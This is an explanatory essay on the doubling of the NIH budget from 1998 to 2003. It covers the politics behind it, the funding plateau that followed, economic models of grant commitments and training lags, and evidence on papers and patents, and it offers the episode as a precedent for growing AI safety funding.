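# Sudden surges in science funding, such as the doubling of the NIH budget, as precedents for AI safety

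## What was the doubling of the NIH budget?

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the medical research agency of the United States government and the world's largest public funder of research. Between 1998 and 2003 Congress doubled its budget, from about $14 billion a year to about $27 billion, and then held it nearly flat. Scientists call the first period "the doubling". The years after 2003 are the plateau, when the budget hardly moved in dollars and shrank once inflation is taken into account. (Budget years begin in October, so the 1998 budget took effect in October 1997.)

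NIH began in 1887 as a one-room laboratory and stayed small until the end of the Second World War. It then inherited 46 contracts from the wartime medical research programme, which became the start of its grants. According to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, expectations were low, and officials told the man they hired to run the grant programme that he need not work more than two hours a day. The agency's budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $959 million in 1965. Sampat credits the growth partly to disease advocates such as Mary Lasker, who turned to research funding as an easier cause after failing to win national health insurance, and partly to legislators who found that championing medical research was popular. NIH now consists of 27 institutes and centers, many of them named after a disease or an organ. Critics have complained since the 1950s that this is a poor way to organize science, but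 it helps NIH win funding because legislators who vote for its budget are visibly voting to fight diseases such as cancer and diabetes.

### How the money reaches a laboratory

NIH employs its own scientists, mostly on a campus in Bethesda, Maryland, but it spends most of its money on grants to universities, medical schools and hospitals. The standard grant, the R01, pays for one scientist's project and team, usually for several years. The scientist chooses the topic and writes a proposal. A panel of outside scientists, called a study section, scores it for merit against competing proposals, and an advisory council reviews it again. The institute then funds the best-ranked proposals until the money runs out.

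The scientist who holds the grant, called the principal investigator, runs the laboratory and uses the grant to pay its staff. They are mainly graduate students working towards a doctorate and postdocs, who already have one and hold temporary research posts. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) points out that these junior people do most of the hands-on work. Postdocs rarely apply for R01 grants. Scientists usually get their first R01 with their first faculty job, and at many research universities they need to win a renewal to get tenure.

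NIH's success rate is the share of reviewed applications it funds in a year. In 1998, NIH funded 4,782 of the 13,666 applications for R01s and equivalent awards from scientists who had held NIH grants before, a success rate of 35%. The rate for first-time applicants was roughly one in five. When the rate is low, people on soft money can lose their salaries, which last only as long as they keep winning grants. Nearly all postdocs and many medical school faculty are in that position.

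Multi-year grants also limit how much NIH can spend on new ones. When NIH awards a four-year grant, it promises money from three budgets that Congress has not yet passed. In any year, earlier promises take up most of its grant money. New awards have to come out of the remainder plus any growth Congress provides.

### How a ten-year plan became a five-year one

The idea of doubling the NIH budget was already old when Congress took it up. Soon after Bill Clinton's election in 1992, the biologists Harold Varmus, Mike Bishop and Marc Kirschner advised him in the journal *Science* to raise the budget by 15% a year, which would double it in five years. They also wanted the success rate for grant applications to return to 30% or more. Clinton made Varmus director of NIH, and about a year after the article Varmus was telling cell biologists that the plan was "simply not realistic". By 1995 he was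 fighting cuts. In a lecture that May, *Biomedical Research Enters the Steady State*, he calculated that the balanced-budget plan then before Congress would cut NIH's purchasing power by nearly a third by 2002.

The mood changed quickly as the deficit shrank. On 21 January 1997, Senator Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to double federal spending on nonmilitary research over ten years, as AIP's *Sen. Gramm Proposed Doubling Federal Research Dollars by 2007* (1997) reported. Under the bill, NIH's budget would have reached $25.5 billion in 2007. The same day, Senator Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, submitted a resolution to double the budget of NIH alone in five years. Each senator cosponsored the other's proposal.

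Mack's speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 15* (1997), is one example of how supporters made the case. He and his wife had both survived cancer. He described a young man, paralysed in an ice hockey game, who had told a Senate hearing that he dreamed of hugging his mother again. Mack argued that a generation earlier, senators would have felt sorry for him and concluded that nothing could be done, but that cures were now within reach if Congress paid for the research. In May 1997 the Senate endorsed the five-year goal by 98 votes to 0, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00078*. This was a "sense of the Senate" vote, which is easier to support unanimously because it appropriates no money. Congress decided the actual funding in its yearly spending bills.

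The White House wanted to raise the NIH budget more slowly than Congress did. The U.S. government's budget proposal for 1999 offered NIH an increase of $1.15 billion, its largest up to then, and a path to just over $20 billion by 2003, a rise of nearly 50%. CancerNetwork reported a final increase of 14.9% for 1999, against the 8.7% Clinton had requested, and called the result a victory for Arlen Specter, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee in charge of the NIH budget. Freeman and Van Reenen give the opposite account, in which a coalition in Congress wanted ten years and the administration chose five, but documents from the time contradict them. Iglehart and Smith (2000), in *Medical Research Funding*, a Congressional Research Service record of a seminar for congressional staff, report that key legislators backed the five-year schedule and the administration favored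 something closer to a decade.

Congress kept up the pace for five years:

| Budget year | NIH budget ($ billion) | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.6 | |
| 1999 | 15.7 | 15% |
| 2000 | 17.9 | 14% |
| 2001 | 20.4 | 14% |
| 2002 | 23.6 | 16% |
| 2003 | 27.2 | 15% |

The dollar figures come from *GOP Delivers on Promise*, a Republican chart whose title shows the party's pride in the result. Democrats had an equal claim to credit. Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, was Specter's regular partner in the Senate, while John Porter, an Illinois Republican, led the effort in the House. George W. Bush backed the goal in his 2000 campaign and completed it in office. Patient groups, scientific societies, universities and the biotechnology industry all lobbied for the money, so successfully that BioCentury's *Fattening up NIH* (2001) called the outcome an embarrassment of riches.

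### What advocates promised, and who warned of the plateau

The main promise was cures, but some predictions were more specific. Much of the lobbying went through the Ad Hoc Group for Medical Research Funding, a coalition of medical schools, scientific societies and patient organizations. Its 2001 appeal to Congress, *FY 2002 Proposal*, predicted that completing the doubling would raise the number of research project grants from 28,000 in 1998 to close to 40,000, and a good proposal's chance of funding to as much as one in three. It also quoted a congressional committee's estimate that public investment in NIH returned 25% to 40% a year to the economy. For a while the one-in-three figure looked right. At a House hearing in March 2002, summarized in *Fundamental Research* (2002), NIH officials said they were funding about a third of applications. When a congressman asked whether the agency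 was absorbing the money effectively, the whole panel answered yes.

Daniel Greenberg, a newspaper columnist who had covered medical research for years, was an early sceptic. He told the 1999 seminar that he did not think NIH could handle the money it already had, and that doubling it in a few years was unlikely to improve matters. He wanted a second agency, far from Bethesda, with none of NIH's staff or traditions. His worry was about management and conservative peer review, and had little to do with what would happen when the growth stopped.

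The second problem was also publicly known before the doubling began. Varmus explained the mechanism in 1995. Around 1990 NIH had lengthened its average grant, which committed more of each year's budget to existing grants. After that, even a slight slowing of growth caused a large drop in the success rate. In a "steady state", he said, new grants have to wait for old ones to expire, and new faculty for old faculty to retire. With two increases still to come, Science's *NIH Prays for a Soft Landing After Its Doubling Ride Ends* (June 2001) reported that the number of new awards might not grow in 2002 because most of the money was already committed to existing grants. The Ad Hoc Group conceded that each year's awards require funding in later years, and that Congress would have to provide it if research was to remain "a plausible career path for aspiring scientists". Its members were still working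 out how much money that would take.

NIH was also planning for the slowdown. In January 2002, Marvin Cassman of the institute for general medical sciences warned a meeting of institute directors that any large swing in success rates was very disruptive to researchers (NIH, *IC Directors' Meeting Highlights*, 2002). He proposed paying out more of each grant in its first year and less in its last, so that NIH would owe less on existing grants once growth slowed. He used charts to test the idea against future budget growth of 6% and 2%.

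Even the lower figure proved optimistic. In February 2003 the Bush administration proposed an increase of only 2% for the following year, which a spokesman for the biochemists' society called "pretty problematical", according to Agres in *Funding 2004*. Congress gave slightly more that year and much less afterwards. People did warn of a plateau, some of them years ahead, but they mostly expected slower growth. Elias Zerhouni, the NIH director at the time, later said that even the gloomiest forecasts had not shown the budget falling behind inflation.

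### The plateau, in dollars and in purchasing power

The budget grew by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, shrank by 0.1% in 2006 and did not change in 2007. Before adjusting for inflation, it stayed roughly level at a little over $28 billion. How much research that money could buy depends on which prices one uses to adjust for inflation.

Unlike the consumer price index, which tracks what households buy, the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index tracks what laboratories buy, mainly the work of trained people, along with equipment and supplies. Laboratory costs rose faster than general prices in this period. *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* found that the biomedical index ran consistently above a broad index of prices across the economy until 2012, when the government lowered the cap on the salaries that grants could pay.

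| | 1998 to 2003 | 2004 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| In dollars | +100% | +2% |
| After consumer price inflation | +76% | −6.6% |
| After biomedical research inflation | +66% | −10.9% |

The adjusted figures come from Freeman and Van Reenen. If a budget doubles while consumer prices rise by about 14%, it buys roughly 1.76 times as much (2 ÷ 1.14). Laboratory prices rose by about 20% over the same five years, which lowers the multiple to 1.66. During the plateau, the dollar budget barely changed, so nearly all of the inflation reduced what NIH could buy. The biomedical index is better for questions about research, while the consumer index is more useful for measuring what taxpayers gave up.

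Most of the new money stayed after the decline, since a budget that gains 66% and then loses 10.9% is still about 48% larger than when it started. Freeman and Van Reenen's claim that the decline undid much of the increase is therefore too strong on their own numbers. The trouble was that laboratories, universities and trainees had planned for continued growth. Zerhouni wrote *NIH in the Post Doubling Era* (2006) to explain to dismayed scientists why grants were now harder to win than before the doubling. He reported that applications for new and competing grants would rise from 24,151 in 1998 to more than 46,000 in 2006.

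The squeeze lasted more than a decade. In 2013 the budget was $29.3 billion, $2.1 billion more than ten years earlier but 21.7% less after inflation, according to *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020*. From 2016 to 2023 the budget grew faster than biomedical inflation every year, reaching $41.4 billion in 2020, but the agency never quite regained its old purchasing power. *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*, a Congressional Research Service budget history by Sekar and Angert (2025), puts the inflation-adjusted 2025 level at 8.8% below the 2003 peak.

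The Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH budget by about 40% for 2026, which would have left it 47.3% below its 2003 peak, when the doubling ended, after adjusting for inflation. Congress rejected the cut. Sekar and Angert (2026), in *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*, estimate that the budget Congress enacted is 10.3% below the peak, which implies that purchasing power fell by less than 2% from the year before.

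Economists soon began to treat the doubling as a lesson for other fields that hoped for a similar surge. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008), which Freeman and Van Reenen wrote when they expected Congress to raise research spending substantially, warned scientists in general that a fast rise followed by a sudden stop strands the people who joined during the rise. The warning is also relevant to AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Funding for that work is now rising quickly, and donors have pledged much larger sums. People planning the field's growth also have to decide how many newcomers to train and how many salaries to promise before they know whether the money will last.

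## Why can fast growth cost more than slow growth?

A research budget that rises quickly and then levels off can cause trouble even if nobody cuts it, for two reasons. A field needs far more newcomers each year while it is growing than after it reaches its new size. After the budget levels off, the funder also still has to pay for multi-year grants it awarded while the budget was rising.

### Newcomers in a growing field

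Freeman and Van Reenen explain the hiring problem with a model that economists developed for factories. When demand for a product rises, firms want more machines and order them quickly. Once they have enough, they only replace the machines that wear out, so orders collapse while sales are still high. Economists call this the accelerator, and use it to explain why investment swings more than consumer spending over the business cycle. Freeman and Van Reenen count scientists where the original model counts machines:

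K(t) = I(t) + (1 − d) × K(t−1)

K(t) is the number of active researchers in year t, I(t) is the number who enter that year, and d is the share who leave each year.

A field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5% of them each year needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If a funder doubles the field in five equal steps of 200, it needs 250 newcomers in the first year, 50 to replace those who leave and 200 to grow. In the fifth year it needs 290, because 90 of its 1,800 researchers leave. In the sixth year the field has reached 2,000 researchers and needs only 100 newcomers to replace those who leave.

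| | Doubling in 5 years | Doubling in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Net growth each year | 200 | 50 |
| Newcomers in the first year | 250 | 100 |
| Newcomers in the last year of growth | 290 | about 148 |
| Newcomers each year afterwards | 100 | 100 |

After the fast doubling, openings fall by about two-thirds in a single year, although the field is larger than ever and nobody has lost a job. After the slow doubling, they fall by about a third.

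In this model the whole swing falls on newcomers, because the share of researchers who leave stays constant. Freeman and Van Reenen think biomedical research works roughly this way. Laboratories rely on students and postdocs, so new money first improves the pay and prospects of people who have just finished training. Those who train late in the surge then compete with many more people for fewer openings. The model allows for some of them to find work in industry, government or teaching, so a fall in academic openings does not measure how many people's training was wasted.

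### When speed itself costs money

The fall in openings hurts newcomers, but it does not prove that fast growth wastes money. To explain how it could, Freeman and Van Reenen add adjustment costs, which are the costs of changing the size of a research effort rather than running it. A growing laboratory has to recruit people, buy equipment and cope with disruption. They assume that these costs are convex, meaning that doubling the size of a year's change more than doubles the cost. They suggest that building five new laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as building one.

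The usual formula for a convex cost squares the change. Adding 1,000 researchers in five steps of 200 then costs 5 × 200² = 200,000 units, while adding them in twenty steps of 50 costs 20 × 50² = 50,000, a quarter as much. In general, growing by D researchers in n equal steps costs D²/n, so taking twice as long halves the total cost.

Everything here depends on the squaring. Other cost curves are just as easy to write down, and they give different answers:

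| Cost of one year's change | Five steps of 200 | Twenty steps of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the change | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Proportional to the change | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Same fixed amount whatever the change | 5 | 20 |

The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. If costs are proportional, speed makes no difference. If every round of expansion has the same fixed cost, slow growth costs four times as much as fast growth, and a single jump is cheapest. Freeman and Van Reenen concede in an endnote that large irreversible fixed costs would favour a sudden shift, though they doubt this describes research as a whole.

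The evidence that adjustment costs rise with the square of the speed of change is weaker than the assumption's popularity among economists suggests. In their survey *Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand*, Hamermesh and Pfann (1996) traced the assumption to a 1960 study of a paint manufacturer, in which a parabola was described as a suitable first approximation of the firm's hiring and layoff costs. Later economists adopted the parabola because it made the mathematics easy, and soon forgot that it was an approximation. There is better evidence that the costs are large. Hamermesh and Pfann report, very tentatively, that hiring and separation can cost as much as a year's pay for an average worker, and that the cost rises steeply with skill.

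The evidence on R&D is no more settled. Freeman and Van Reenen cite several studies that found higher adjustment costs for R&D than for other investment. Bloom (2007), in *Uncertainty and the Dynamics of R&D*, found that American manufacturers change their R&D spending slowly. The correlation between a firm's R&D rate and its rate two years earlier was 0.69, compared with 0.27 for ordinary investment. Firms would behave that way if changing R&D spending were expensive, but costs merely proportional to the size of the change could produce the same pattern. Bloom used both proportional costs and costs that rise with the square of the change because the literature contained no direct estimates of the adjustment costs of R&D.

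There is still good reason to expect convex costs in a field that doubles quickly. A whole field can't hire experienced people from rivals as a single firm can, and its senior scientists can supervise only so many newcomers at once. If the supply of trained people barely grows in the short run, extra money raises their salaries and buys little extra research. Freeman and Van Reenen think this happened after 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik set off a rush of American research spending and most of the available scientists were American. By the time the NIH budget doubled, laboratories could recruit abroad, so Freeman and Van Reenen expected more of the money to pay for additional people. A field with a large pool of qualified outsiders can therefore grow faster before its costs start to climb.

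The fourfold difference also assumes that the squared cost applies only to net growth. Hamermesh and Pfann separate the cost of changing the size of a workforce from the cost of recruiting and training individuals, including replacements for people who leave. If the squared cost applies to all newcomers, the fast doubling costs only about 1.7 times as much as the slow one over twenty years.

These calculations also put no value on having the research sooner. Over the same twenty years, the fast route supplies 38,000 researcher-years and the slow route 30,500, about a fifth less. If that loss is left out, D²/n keeps falling as n grows, so the formula always favors a slower increase. Freeman and Van Reenen discount later benefits, but they say they ignore any further advantage of early research, such as discoveries that make later work more productive. They argue that such gains must eventually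 diminish while adjustment costs keep rising. This shows that some increases are too fast, but not that the five-year doubling was. In Issues in Science and Technology, they accept that sharp increases are sometimes better than steady growth, and a deadline is the most obvious case.

### How old promises crowd out new grants

Multi-year grants cause a different problem, which would exist even if hiring and training were free. Imagine an agency with a budget of 100 that awards four-year grants and pays a quarter of each one every year. If the budget has been flat for a long time, 75 goes to grants from the previous three years and 25 to new ones. Now the budget rises by 10% and stays there:

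| Year | Budget | Owed to earlier grants | Left for new grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 110 | 75 | 35 |
| 2 | 110 | 85 | 25 |
| 3 | 110 | 85 | 25 |
| 4 | 110 | 85 | 25 |
| 5 | 110 | 75 | 35 |

The agency's commitments to existing grants do not grow with its budget, so in the first year the whole increase goes to new grants, which get 40% more money. A year later the agency must also pay the second instalment on those extra grants, so the money for new grants falls by 29%, back to its original level of 25, even though the budget is at a record high. The money becomes available again when the extra grants end, so funding for new grants surges every four years.

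Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012), in *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels*, turned this into a small model of NIH. B(y) is the research budget in year y, and F(y) is the money left for new grants:

F(y) = B(y) − [F(y−1) + F(y−2) + F(y−3)]

Subtracting the same equation for the year before gives a form that is easier to read:

F(y) = F(y−4) + [B(y) − B(y−1)]

The money an agency has for new grants this year equals the amount it gave out in new grants four years ago, plus any growth in its budget. Zerhouni described NIH's position in 2006 in almost the same way, but put the gap at four to five years.

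Larson and colleagues call the magnification the Rule of Four. Starting from a steady state, a change of X% in the budget changes the money for new grants by 4X% that year. The multiplier is the average length of a grant in years, which here is four. The rule also applies to cuts. In 2012, when Congress was considering a cut of about 7.8% to research agencies, Larson and colleagues calculated that money for new NIH grants would fall by 31.2%.

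One-off windfalls cause the largest swings in new grants, because an agency that cannot save money has to commit it at once. *Booms and Busts in NIH Funding* gives an example in which the budget rises by 20% for one year and then returns to normal. New grants rise from 25 to 45, then fall to 5. Larson and colleagues found that after a one-year rise of 25%, the agency could make no new grants the following year.

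They then applied the model to a doubling from $10 billion in 1998 to $20 billion in 2003, with a flat budget afterwards. They assumed that every grant lasted four years and paid the same amount each year. They compared several ways of getting from one figure to the other:

| Budget path | Largest yearly rise in money for new grants | Change in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps of $2 billion | +80% | −31% |
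| Equal growth of 14.9% a year | +59% | −36% |
| Steps adjusted by hand | +40% | −25% |
| Steps chosen by an optimizer | +42% | 0% |

If the budget rises in equal steps, new grants get an unusually large amount of money in 2003, because the large batch of grants from 1999 expires while the budget is still growing. In 2004 the growth stops and new grants get nearly a third less. The optimizer's budgets for 1999 to 2002 were about $11.0, $13.5, $16.0 and $18.5 billion, followed by $20 billion, so the first and last steps were smaller than those in between. On that path, the money for new grants reaches its permanent level of $5 billion in 2000 and stays there.

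Commitments to existing grants are a weaker argument for slow growth than adjustment costs are. An agency can double its budget in five years without a later drop in new grants if the yearly increases follow the right pattern. But planning that pattern requires knowing in the first year when the growth will end, and Congress decides NIH's budget one year at a time.

Larson and colleagues also tried varying the length of grants. With equal budget steps and a mixture of three-, four- and five-year grants from 1999 onwards, the fall after the doubling shrank from 31% to 2%, but the 80% jump at the start remained. To reduce the jump as well, NIH would have had to start changing its grants in 1995, four years before the first large increase, which they considered infeasible.

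### How well the model fits NIH

In practice, money for new grants moved in the predicted directions but by much less. According to Larson and colleagues, NIH's spending on research project grants rose by 13% in 1999. Under the Rule of Four, money for new grants should have risen by 52%, but it rose by 31%. Growth then slowed to 4% in 2001 and 5% in 2002, before picking up to 10% in 2003, four years after the first jump. There was a rise of 2% in 2004 and a fall of 5% in 2005, far smaller than the drop of a third in the model. As expected, the share of grant money owed to earlier awards was well below 75% early in the doubling and rose above 75% after 2003.

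Some of the mismatch arises because the rule assumes a long period of flat budgets, and NIH's budget had been growing before 1998. NIH also reacted to the money, at first by making grants larger. Jeremy Berg, who became director of NIH's institute for general medical sciences in 2003, recalls in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* that many institutes also used the extra money to start large team projects, often costing several million dollars each. These projects let NIH experiment with new ways of supporting science. They also kept success rates from rising far above their usual level, a rise that Berg suggests might have been politically awkward.

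Berg built his own version of the model, in which all grants last four years and their average size keeps up with laboratory prices. It closely matches the yearly number of new awards except between 2000 and 2006, when the team projects distort the comparison. He then added a formula that estimates applications from the two previous years' budgets. Together, the model and formula predict success rates that have a correlation of 0.83 with NIH's actual rates, and they reproduce the sharp fall after the doubling. That is impressive for a forecast that uses only budgets and prices, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of earlier grant commitments than it looks, because Berg fitted the application formula to the record it was meant to explain. The formula also predicted a large rise in applications from 2022 that did not happen.

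Zerhouni's forecast was a fairer test because he published it in advance. In November 2006 he wrote that the large awards of 2003 to 2005 would free up money for new grants as they expired. The next year NIH's budget was flat, and the number of R01 awards for new projects rose from 3,612 to 3,961. Expiring grants may not explain the whole increase, since Freeman and Van Reenen report that NIH also squeezed the budgets of existing projects that year.

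In 2025 NIH made far fewer new awards on nearly the same total budget. It began paying for more grants in full at the start, so a four-year grant could use up money that would otherwise have paid for the first year of four grants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026), the success rate for research project grants fell from 19% to 13% at a similar level of funding. Applications rose by 13%, which would have lowered the rate to about 17% if NIH had made as many awards as before. The rest of the fall implies about 23% fewer awards. Paying for more grants upfront reduced new awards, as the arithmetic predicts, but it may not account for the whole drop, because NIH was also terminating and delaying grants that year. Once the older grants expire, NIH will owe less of each year's budget to grants made in earlier years.

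### The training lag

New researchers spend years in training, so their numbers depend on conditions in the field when they began. Both models leave out this delay and treat newcomers as available whenever someone is ready to hire them. A principal investigator with a new grant takes on graduate students because there is work to do now and money to pay for it. Nobody has to check how many independent posts will exist when those students finish.

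Suppose training in the field of 1,000 takes five years, and universities admit as many students each year as there are openings that year. During the fast doubling there are 1,350 openings, but only 250 people finish training, because universities admitted them when the field was small. Laboratories have to fill the other posts from abroad, from neighbouring fields or from a backlog of postdocs. Over the next five years the 1,350 students admitted during the surge finish their training, but there are only 500 openings, so candidates outnumber posts by 850 even though the field has not shrunk. In the five years after the slow doubling, the excess is about 210.

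This simplified example leaves out students who quit or notice that prospects are getting worse, but it shows how the same surge can produce a shortage of scientists and then a surplus. During the shortage, employers and universities have good reason to call for more training, but the people who respond finish their training after the surplus has begun.

New research buildings also take time to complete. Zerhouni cited an estimate that American institutions put $3.2 billion into such buildings from 1990 to 1997, and $15 billion over the ten years that followed. Some of the money was borrowed. He blamed this expansion for the surge in applications at the end of the doubling, because the laboratories and their scientists were ready only after NIH's budget stopped growing.

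The lag also slows recovery from a cut, since a field cannot quickly replace people who have left. *The Aftershock*, a simulation based on 32 datasets from 1995 to 2024, models a 40% cut to NIH that Congress reverses after four years. In its preliminary results, the academic workforce, fundamental research and clinical trials all remain below where they would have been without the cut.

Timing distinguishes the lag from the effect of old promises. If old promises were the whole problem, grants would become scarce as soon as growth stopped, and the shortage would begin to ease about four years later, when the grants from the surge expired. A surplus of trained people would build up more slowly and last much longer. In Berg's figures, NIH's success rate fell from above 30% to about 20% within a couple of years of 2003, which fits the effect of old promises. But the rate then stayed close to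 20% for two decades, long after every grant from the doubling had ended, so something else must have kept it down. A lasting increase in the number of scientists who need grants is an obvious candidate.

Whether costs are convex is much harder to test. Nobody ran a slow doubling alongside the fast one, so we can't directly compare their costs. If rushing did waste money, the closest thing to evidence would be research output that rose by less than spending did.

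## Did the doubling produce more or better science?

People who call the doubling a failure can mean that NIH research is not worth its cost, that the extra money from 1998 to 2003 bought little, or that the same money would have bought more if Congress had spread it over more years. Most of the evidence is about the value of NIH grants in ordinary times. Much less is about what the extra money bought, and almost none is about whether a slower increase would have worked better.

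### Counting papers

The case that the extra money bought little rests mainly on counts of published papers. *Is the NIH budget saturated?* (Sachs, 2007) searched a large index of journals for papers matching the keyword "biology", and compared American laboratories with those in the rest of the world, where budgets had not doubled. Sachs, a professor of physiology, expected American output to jump after 1999, but it rose steadily, as did output abroad. Searches for "neuron", "RNA", "DNA" and "disease" gave similar results. Sachs concluded that NIH was funding some great science but spending its budget inefficiently.

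His figures do show a slight acceleration. American papers on neurons grew by 2.9% a year from 1996 to 1999 and by 3.6% a year from 1999 to 2005, which put the 2005 total about 4% above the earlier trend. That gain may have nothing to do with NIH. The index grew from 4,500 to 6,500 journals between 1994 and 2006, or about 3% a year, so the number of papers in it would have risen anyway.

Freeman and Van Reenen also cite National Science Foundation figures showing that biology and medicine took a growing share of the US basic research budget between 1995 and 2005, but their share of American scientific papers did not rise.

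Raw counts can also support the opposite conclusion. McNally (2012), in *Advocacy*, a presidential address to the American Society for Clinical Investigation, plotted the yearly number of papers on cancer and cardiovascular disease and credited the doubling with effectively doubling scientific output. She dated the doubling from 1996 to 2005, a longer period in which the number of papers would have grown anyway. *The Research Boomerang* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2009) claimed instead that the doubling had led to less biomedical research, although it also described output as continuing at its old rate.

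### The missing comparison

Judging the doubling requires comparing American biomedical research with what it would have been without the doubling (the counterfactual). None of these counts provides that counterfactual.

The NIH budget would probably have grown even without the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen report that it rose by 40% after consumer price inflation in the decade before the doubling, or about 3.4% a year. At that pace it would have been 18% larger in 2003 than in 1998. It was 76% larger, which put it about 49% above its old trend. So even if research output rose in proportion to spending, the doubling would have increased output by about half, rather than twofold.

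Sachs's counts also stop too early. An NIH institute director suggested to him that new funding takes time to produce papers. Sachs replied that the delay would have to be longer than ten years, which is implausible when NIH grants last three to five. But the large increases ran from 1999 to 2003, and his counts end in 2005, when a scientist who won a four-year grant in 2003 was only halfway through it. Sachs also thought it significant that the number of papers did not fall after 2003, but by 2005 the budget had not fallen either; its growth had only slowed.

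Foreign science is a poor guide to what American science would have produced without the doubling, because it was growing for unrelated reasons. The number of Chinese papers on neurons grew by about 40% a year both before and after 1999. The share of American papers that are in biology and medicine is a better comparison because it stays within one country, but it changes little when output in those fields rises. If they produced half of all papers and a surge raised their output by 10%, their share would rise only from 50% to 52.4%. Modest growth in physics or engineering could hide that increase.

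Paper counts also don't measure quality. A laboratory with more money might run one large study instead of three small ones. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, most scientists believe the doubling considerably sped up biomedical discovery. They found no clear sign of this in the data, but acknowledged that they could not rule it out without a counterfactual or some adjustment for quality.

### What one more grant produces

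Economists have had more success measuring what a single grant adds. Because NIH funds proposals roughly in order of their scores, applicants just above the cut-off closely resemble those just below it. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used applications from 1980 to 2000 to compare the two groups' later publications. An early version of their study, which Freeman and Van Reenen cite, found only a small effect, though a larger one for younger scientists. The version published in 2011 found that winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

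That looks like a terrible return, and it applies to the scientists a larger budget would add, those who would otherwise have just missed the cut-off. But the comparison probably understates what the grants do for science as a whole. Many scientists who miss an NIH grant find money elsewhere and carry on, so they publish nearly as much as the winners. The comparison leaves out the loss to other scientists whom that money could have supported.

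It also counts only the applicant's own papers, although students, postdocs and staff do much of the work. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (Sattari, Bae and colleagues, 2022) used university payment records to identify everyone employed on a grant and traced all their papers. The study compared each laboratory with itself in better- and worse-funded years. An extra $100,000 led to about 0.8 more papers, over half of them in the third year after the money arrived. Papers that acknowledged the grant rose by only about 0.12. Most of the additional papers did not name the principal investigator as an author. The true effect could be smaller, because NIH may spot laboratories that are about to do well and give them more money.

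Returns still diminish sharply in these figures. The average laboratory spent about $362,000 a year, and its people published 27 papers. An extra $100,000 is therefore a 28% increase in money for a 3% increase in papers. (The gap is partly an artefact, because the 27 papers include work that other funders paid for.)

At that rate, a budget 49% above trend would raise output by about 5%. The number of neuron papers Sachs counted was about 4% above trend. The match is probably luck, since one keyword is a small sample and the doubling created new grants as well as larger ones. But the lack of a visible jump proves little, because even if the extra money bought as much research as additional NIH money normally does, the effect would be hard to see on a chart of yearly papers.

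Sattari and colleagues found that the average citation impact of a laboratory's papers hardly changed with its funding. Well-funded laboratories did produce more highly cited top papers, but they had also done so before they received the money.

Other research on grants gives mixed results. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013) found that Canadian scientists with larger grants had more impact, but that funding accounted for at most 28% of the variation between scientists. It also cites Jeremy Berg's earlier finding that the productivity of NIH researchers levelled off above about $700,000 a year. In Britain, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) found that winners of early-career awards later raised considerably more research money than unsuccessful applicants, but published no more papers and attracted no more citations. By contrast,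 *Human capital, gender, institutional environment and research funding* (2025) found that German psychologists who received grants published 44% more than their earlier records would predict.

NIH put some of the new money into larger grants and big team projects. If returns fall as a laboratory gets richer, an additional dollar there was likely to yield the fewest papers, although papers may be the wrong measure for a large clinical trial or a shared database.

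### Patents and drugs

Supporters of the doubling had promised Congress cures, and papers are only an early step towards them. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) examines a later step, patents held by private companies. NIH and drug companies both fund fields that look exciting, so the researchers had to separate the effect of NIH money from the promise of the research.

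Azoulay and colleagues found a source of luck in the way NIH ranks applications. Each study section ranks the proposals in its own branch of science. An institute then merges the rankings from many study sections into one list and funds it from the top. Near the cut-off, merging the lists can leave one proposal funded and an equally good one from another branch unfunded. The team took the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off. By chance alone, a research area would win funding for about half of its applications in that group. If an area won more than half, the team treated the excess as a windfall, after allowing for the applications' scores.

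An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two to three grants. This figure counts all related private patents, including those that do not cite NIH research, so it is net of any cuts companies made to their own work in response to the government funding. Around half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the NIH institute was paying to study.

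The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.37 and a 95% range from about zero to 5.4. Earlier versions gave different figures. *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a summary by NBER, the economic research organization that circulated the draft, gives 3.1. The abstract of the working paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) gives 2.3, which Sampat, a coauthor, repeats in his 2026 survey. These differences are small compared with the margin of error.

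This is good evidence that NIH money has value, but weak evidence about the doubling. The estimate pools grants from 1980 to 2005 and relies on small, unexpected windfalls. An area that gets a windfall can hire people from areas that did not, but a whole field cannot do this when its funding doubles at once. Estimating the doubling's patents by multiplying 2.7 by the billions it added would assume that returns held up during the surge, which is the point in dispute.

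In 2025 Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Sampat asked what would have happened to drug development if NIH had been 40% smaller from 1980 to 2007. They used NIH's priority lists to find the grants a smaller agency would not have made, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*. They looked for that research in the patents of 557 small-molecule drugs, mostly pills, that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023.

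| Link between a drug's patents and NIH research | Share of the 557 drugs |
|---|---|
| Cite at least one NIH-funded paper | 59.4% |
| Cite at least one paper from a grant that a smaller NIH would not have made | 51.4% |
| Have at least a quarter of their citations to such papers | 11.7% |
| Have a direct link to an NIH grant | 7.1% |
| Have a direct link to a grant that a smaller NIH would not have made | 2.5% |

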